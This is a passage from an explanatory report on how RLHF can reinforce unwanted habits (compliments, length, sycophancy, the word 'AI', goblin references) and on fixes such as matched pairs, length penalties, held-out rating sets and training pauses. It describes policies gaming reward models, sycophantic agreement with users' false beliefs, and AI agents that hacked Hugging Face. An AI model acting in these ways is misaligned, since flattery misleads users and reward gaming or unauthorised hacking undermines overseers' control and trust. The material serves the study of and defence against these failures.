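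The check has to use the reward that the training algorithm receives. In the 2019 run, the reward model had apparently learned the raters' rules well, so its raw scores would have passed the check. A stricter version trains a copy of the policy for a few steps and confirms that good answers have become more likely. Neither version detects an unintended preference, because a reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still score an answer higher for including a compliment.

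Reading samples during training catches faults that appear only as the policy changes. Once half of the 2019 policy's output was explicit, a sample of 20 continuations would have contained about ten explicit ones. But the researchers were asleep, so a program would have had to check the samples. Rare habits require far larger samples. If 0.3% of answers mention goblins, a batch of 20 has a 6% chance of including one, so the developer has to count words across thousands of answers and know which words to count.

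### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's 2019 post on the GPT-2 experiments proposed a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers pull to stop production when they see a defect. With such a mechanism, any labeller could have stopped the training run.

No laboratory appears to have reported giving raters this power. The closest rule is one OpenAI announced in August 2026, after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), automated monitors alert OpenAI's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The teams must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. As with the cord, doubt is enough to stop work, but a program raises the alarm and staff decide whether to pause.

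Two laboratories have paused some training after concerns about rogue agents. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks, which it used to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some advanced training. Neither account mentions complaints from raters.

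The main drawback of a cord that lets any rater stop training is false alarms. If each of 40 raters wrongly stopped the run on one day in 100, training would halt on about a third of all days. Requiring two raters to agree would cut that to about 6%, if their mistakes were independent.

Giving raters the power to halt training would also miss slow drift, because a rater who sees one compliment can't tell that compliments have doubled since last month. It works only if raters see the policy's output while it trains. With batched collection they see it afterwards, so they would need the power to block the next round instead.

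### Matched pairs as a repair

Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature can correct a reward gap as well as measure it. The developer can add the pairs to the training data as ties, or include the choices of raters who have no preference, which split evenly. Either way, the training data then contains direct evidence that the feature should not affect the reward.

In the earlier example, the word "essentially" appeared in only one answer in 40 comparisons, and that answer won 36 of them. For a reward model that can detect only the word, adding matched pairs has the following effect:

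| Matched pairs added | Reward gap | Odds of the word multiplied by, at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 81 | Over 3 billion |
| 40 | 0.85 | 5.4 | About 4,800 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

A few dozen comparison pairs remove most of the gap, but the remainder still matters under strong optimisation. If raters do like the feature, their choices will confirm the preference, and the developer has to overrule them by recording the pairs as ties.

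Somebody must also suspect the feature first. Hahm and colleagues tested a way to find features that nobody suspects. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether each prompt's answers fell into two distinct clusters, one scoring higher than the other. The test flagged 50 prompts for the policy whose better answers mentioned "AI", and two for an ordinary policy. The most common word pair in the flagged prompts was "can you", which the researchers had used to trigger the habit.

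However, the method had a false positive rate of 56%, and the researchers consider it of limited practical use as a detector. There may also be no telltale phrase to find. When they trained a policy to link "AI" with quality on every kind of prompt, best-of-16 sampling still raised the word's share from 45.4% to 97.2%.

Even if a reward model doesn't favor a feature on matched pairs, the feature may keep spreading. The word "AI" became more common even under outside reward models that gave it lower scores, because the policy's better answers contained it. To prevent this, the developer needs good answers without the word, and could get them by rewriting some of the policy's own answers.

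### Charging for length

When a program can count a feature, the developer can subtract a penalty for it from the answer's score. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for length in *RLHF Workflow*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of DPO, using 20,000 prompts per round. A reward model, rather than human raters, ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

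The trained model's answers became much longer than those of the model it started from, although the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length, at 0.06 on average. The researchers then repeated the training with

adjusted score = score − 0.001 × number of characters.

An answer with 1,000 extra characters therefore had to be a full point better to score the same. The new model's answers were 42% shorter on average, with mixed effects on quality:

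| Test | Without the charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Chat-Arena-Hard, win rate | 29.1% | 22.1% |
| GSM-8K, maths problems | 80.7% | 78.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 64.6% | 66.5% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that the Chat-Arena-Hard score fell because that test favours long answers. Results from a third model, which they trained on a reward model with a stronger preference for length, support this. That model wrote the longest answers and beat the concise model on Chat-Arena-Hard, by 24.3% to 22.1%, but scored only 20.7% on the length-adjusted test. Still, the length penalty may have removed some useful text, and these scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

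A fixed penalty on length reduces the reward for a necessary explanation as much as for a repetitive one of the same length. It also does nothing about habits that add no length, such as agreeing with a user instead of correcting them.

### The smallest correction for sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a charge for agreement with a user's false belief. As before, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the reference model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among its correcting ones. Sycophancy rises when m₁ is larger. Subtracting λ points from every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), so the two averages become equal when

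λ = β log(m₁ / m₀).

If m₁ is already smaller, λ is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The feature that wins 55% of comparisons has a gap of 0.2 on every answer, so its correction is 0.2.

When scores vary, the penalty λ needed to keep agreement from rising depends on β. In the earlier example of light and heavy training, one in ten agreeing answers scored 3, while the rest scored below the corrections. With β at 2, no penalty is needed. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.86 keeps agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 85%. But about 98% of the agreeing answers are then of the kind that scores 3, compared with 10% before training. If those answers score well because they are more persuasive, holding the total share of agreeing answers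 steady may not protect users.

Computing λ for each prompt that contains a false belief would require scoring many answers that agree with the belief and many that correct it, so the researchers also propose using a single λ for all such prompts. This stops sycophancy from rising on average, though it can still rise on some prompts.

The developer also needs to know when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Suppose 10% of answers agree, the reward gap is 0.2, β is 0.1, and a detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers. With a penalty of 0.2 on the answers it catches, agreement still rises to 20%, and the undetected share of agreeing answers grows from a fifth to about two thirds. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors in this way.

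The paper does not train a policy with the correction. It cites a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show that the smallest correction preserves more quality than a cruder penalty.

### Reward models built to resist false clues

Some reward models are meant to ignore misleading features without anyone having to specify those features. Hahm and colleagues tried three on their "AI" comparisons. InfoRM compresses its internal representation of an answer, which is meant to discard information irrelevant to the preference. WARM averages the weights of several reward models that started from the same network but were trained with different settings. RRM adds artificial comparisons designed to separate the qualities that answer the prompt from irrelevant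 ones.

The researchers trained the policy on each with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. About 19% of its answers mentioned "AI" at the start. A 50% win rate against the initial policy would mean no improvement in quality.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

InfoRM and RRM limited the use of the word, but they also lost most of the improvement in quality. This looks more like slower learning than successfully distinguishing the word from quality. Under best-of-N sampling, use of the word and the win rate rose together in nearly the same way for all three.

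The result isn't surprising, because in almost every comparison where only one answer mentioned "AI", that answer was also the better one. The comparisons therefore contained hardly any evidence that could separate mentioning "AI" from being the better answer, however the reward model processed them. These methods may do better when the correlation is weaker and more comparisons contradict the false clue.

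### Keeping rounds from building on one another

Collecting ratings in batches lets the developer pause between rounds to inspect the ratings, test the reward model and decide whether to continue. But new objections have no effect until the next round.

Restarting each round from the reference model keeps a constant reward gap from compounding, and was the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. It discards the previous round's optimisation, but OpenAI argued in a 2019 post that this is acceptable because human ratings are too expensive for there ever to be many to retrain on.

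Dong and colleagues started each round from the latest policy instead of restarting, but kept measuring the KL penalty against the original model. This halved their training time, and they saw no loss of performance. Their comparison covered general performance, so it doesn't show whether their method limited the growth of unwanted habits as well as restarting did.

Retraining the reward model on the comparisons from every round preserves evidence from before a habit became universal, but each retraining takes more compute than the last. With four equal batches, the developer processes ten batches in total instead of four. Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds to reduce this computation, and making sure that every prompt appeared exactly once helped only slightly.

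These measures don't remove a preference that returns in every round. Dong and colleagues pooled their data and kept the original model as the reference, but their model's answers still grew long because the same reward model gave longer answers higher scores throughout.

A fixed set of human-rated answers would show whether raters' standards are changing. The developer sets aside, say, 1,000 comparisons, including matched pairs that differ in a known feature, such as whether the answer contains a compliment. It never trains on these comparisons, but tests every new reward model on them. New raters also judge the same pairs in each round, mixed in with ordinary work so that they can't recognise them. If answers with a compliment won 50% of these comparisons last year and win 56% now, the raters' preferences have changed, since the answers are the same. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error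 of that difference is at most about 2.2 percentage points.

The case for such a set rests on this reasoning rather than on an experiment. The developer has to pay for ratings that aren't used in training, and the set can't test a habit that arose after its answers were written unless the developer adds new pairs. It also loses its value if developers repeatedly adjust the reward model to score well on it, because it then becomes part of the loop.

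### Removing the goblins

OpenAI intervened at several points in the feedback loop behind the goblin habit. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them.

The reward and the data needed separate fixes. In the earlier example, where half of the fine-tuning examples were rollouts, the word appeared in 2.63% of answers by the fifth generation. If the developer removed only the reward, that share would fall gradually, to 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.4% over the next three generations, because reused answers would keep reintroducing the word. If the developer also filtered out nine in ten of the rollouts that mentioned goblins, the share would fall to about 0.2% in one generation.

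A filter alone would eventually hold the word just below 0.2%. But the reward would still be higher for playful language, including any odd words missing from the filter's list. A broad list can also delete good answers about folklore or, if it includes "frog", about animals.

OpenAI was already training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so these repairs came too late for that model. Retiring a personality in the product can't remove what a model has learned from its data. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

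OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex's developer prompt, the standing directions that the company gives the model. An instruction takes effect immediately, without retraining, but it covers only the product that uses it and leaves the underlying tendency in place. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

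OpenAI jokes in the post that Codex is itself "quite nerdy". If its prompt evokes a persona close to the one that learned the habit, Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that goblins would appear more often in Codex's output than elsewhere. OpenAI reports no test of this.

### Reviews before launch

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed how it approves models. It said in a post on May 2, 2025 that problems with behaviour, including personality and reliability, could block a launch, and that qualitative warnings could be enough to block one even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early.

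These changes address the specific mistakes of April 2025. They help less with faults that nobody considers serious enough to block a launch, such as the goblins in GPT-5.1 six months later.

### A check over two rounds

A team can use three measurements to test whether a suspected habit is part of a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose the habit is opening with a compliment, β is 0.5, and each round starts from the latest policy.

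1. Share: sample 2,000 answers to the same prompts before training and after each round, and count the compliments.

2. Reward gap: write 1,000 matched pairs, with and without a compliment, and have each round's reward model score them. Use the scores that reach the training algorithm, so that a reversed sign shows up.

3. Human win rate: in each round, ask new raters to choose between the answers in the same pairs.

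This example keeps the scores on their original scale, where a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% win rate. If the developer rescales the scores or changes β, the team should compare the gap divided by β across rounds.

| Share before, after round 1, after round 2 | Reward gap, rounds 1 and 2 | Human win rate, rounds 1 and 2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 3.9%, 10% | 0.35, 0.50 | 50%, 50% | Self-reinforcing: the reward model credits compliments for something else |
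| 2%, 3.9%, 10% | 0.35, 0.50 | 59%, 62% | Self-reinforcing: raters like compliments, perhaps increasingly |
| 2%, 4.3%, 13% | 0.40, 0.60 | 40%, 35% | Self-reinforcing: raters object, but the sign is reversed |
| 2%, 3.9%, 5.3% | 0.35, 0.15 | 59%, 54% | Corrective: raters are tiring of compliments |
| 2%, 3.9%, 7.5% | −0.10, −0.10 | 48%, 48% | Compliments spread for another reason |

The warning sign is a share that rises in both rounds while the reward gap stays positive and doesn't shrink. A rising share alone isn't enough, because the share also rises when raters are tiring of compliments and the loop is settling. If each round restarted from the reference model, gaps of 0.35 and 0.50 would give shares of 3.9% and 5.3%, while a constant gap of 0.35 would give 3.9% both times. A further rise after a restart therefore suggests that the reward gap has grown or something else has changed.

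The right intervention depends on the human win rate. If raters are indifferent to compliments, adding matched pairs labeled as ties to the training data should shrink the gap in reward scores. If raters prefer compliments, more ratings of the same kind will only confirm that preference, so the developer needs to add a penalty for compliments or give raters different instructions. If the reward scores are the reverse of the raters' choices, the team should stop the run and look for a coding error.

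With samples of this size, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is small enough to distinguish 50% from 59% easily, but reliably detecting a rise from 59% to 62% would take about 3,000 pairs in each round.

When compliments spread despite a negative gap, the team can compare the scores of the policy's own answers that contain compliments with the scores of those that don't. If the answers with compliments score much higher, the policy's better answers probably tend to contain them, as with "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. If not, the team can count the compliments in the rollouts reused as fine-tuning data to see whether old answers are reintroducing them.
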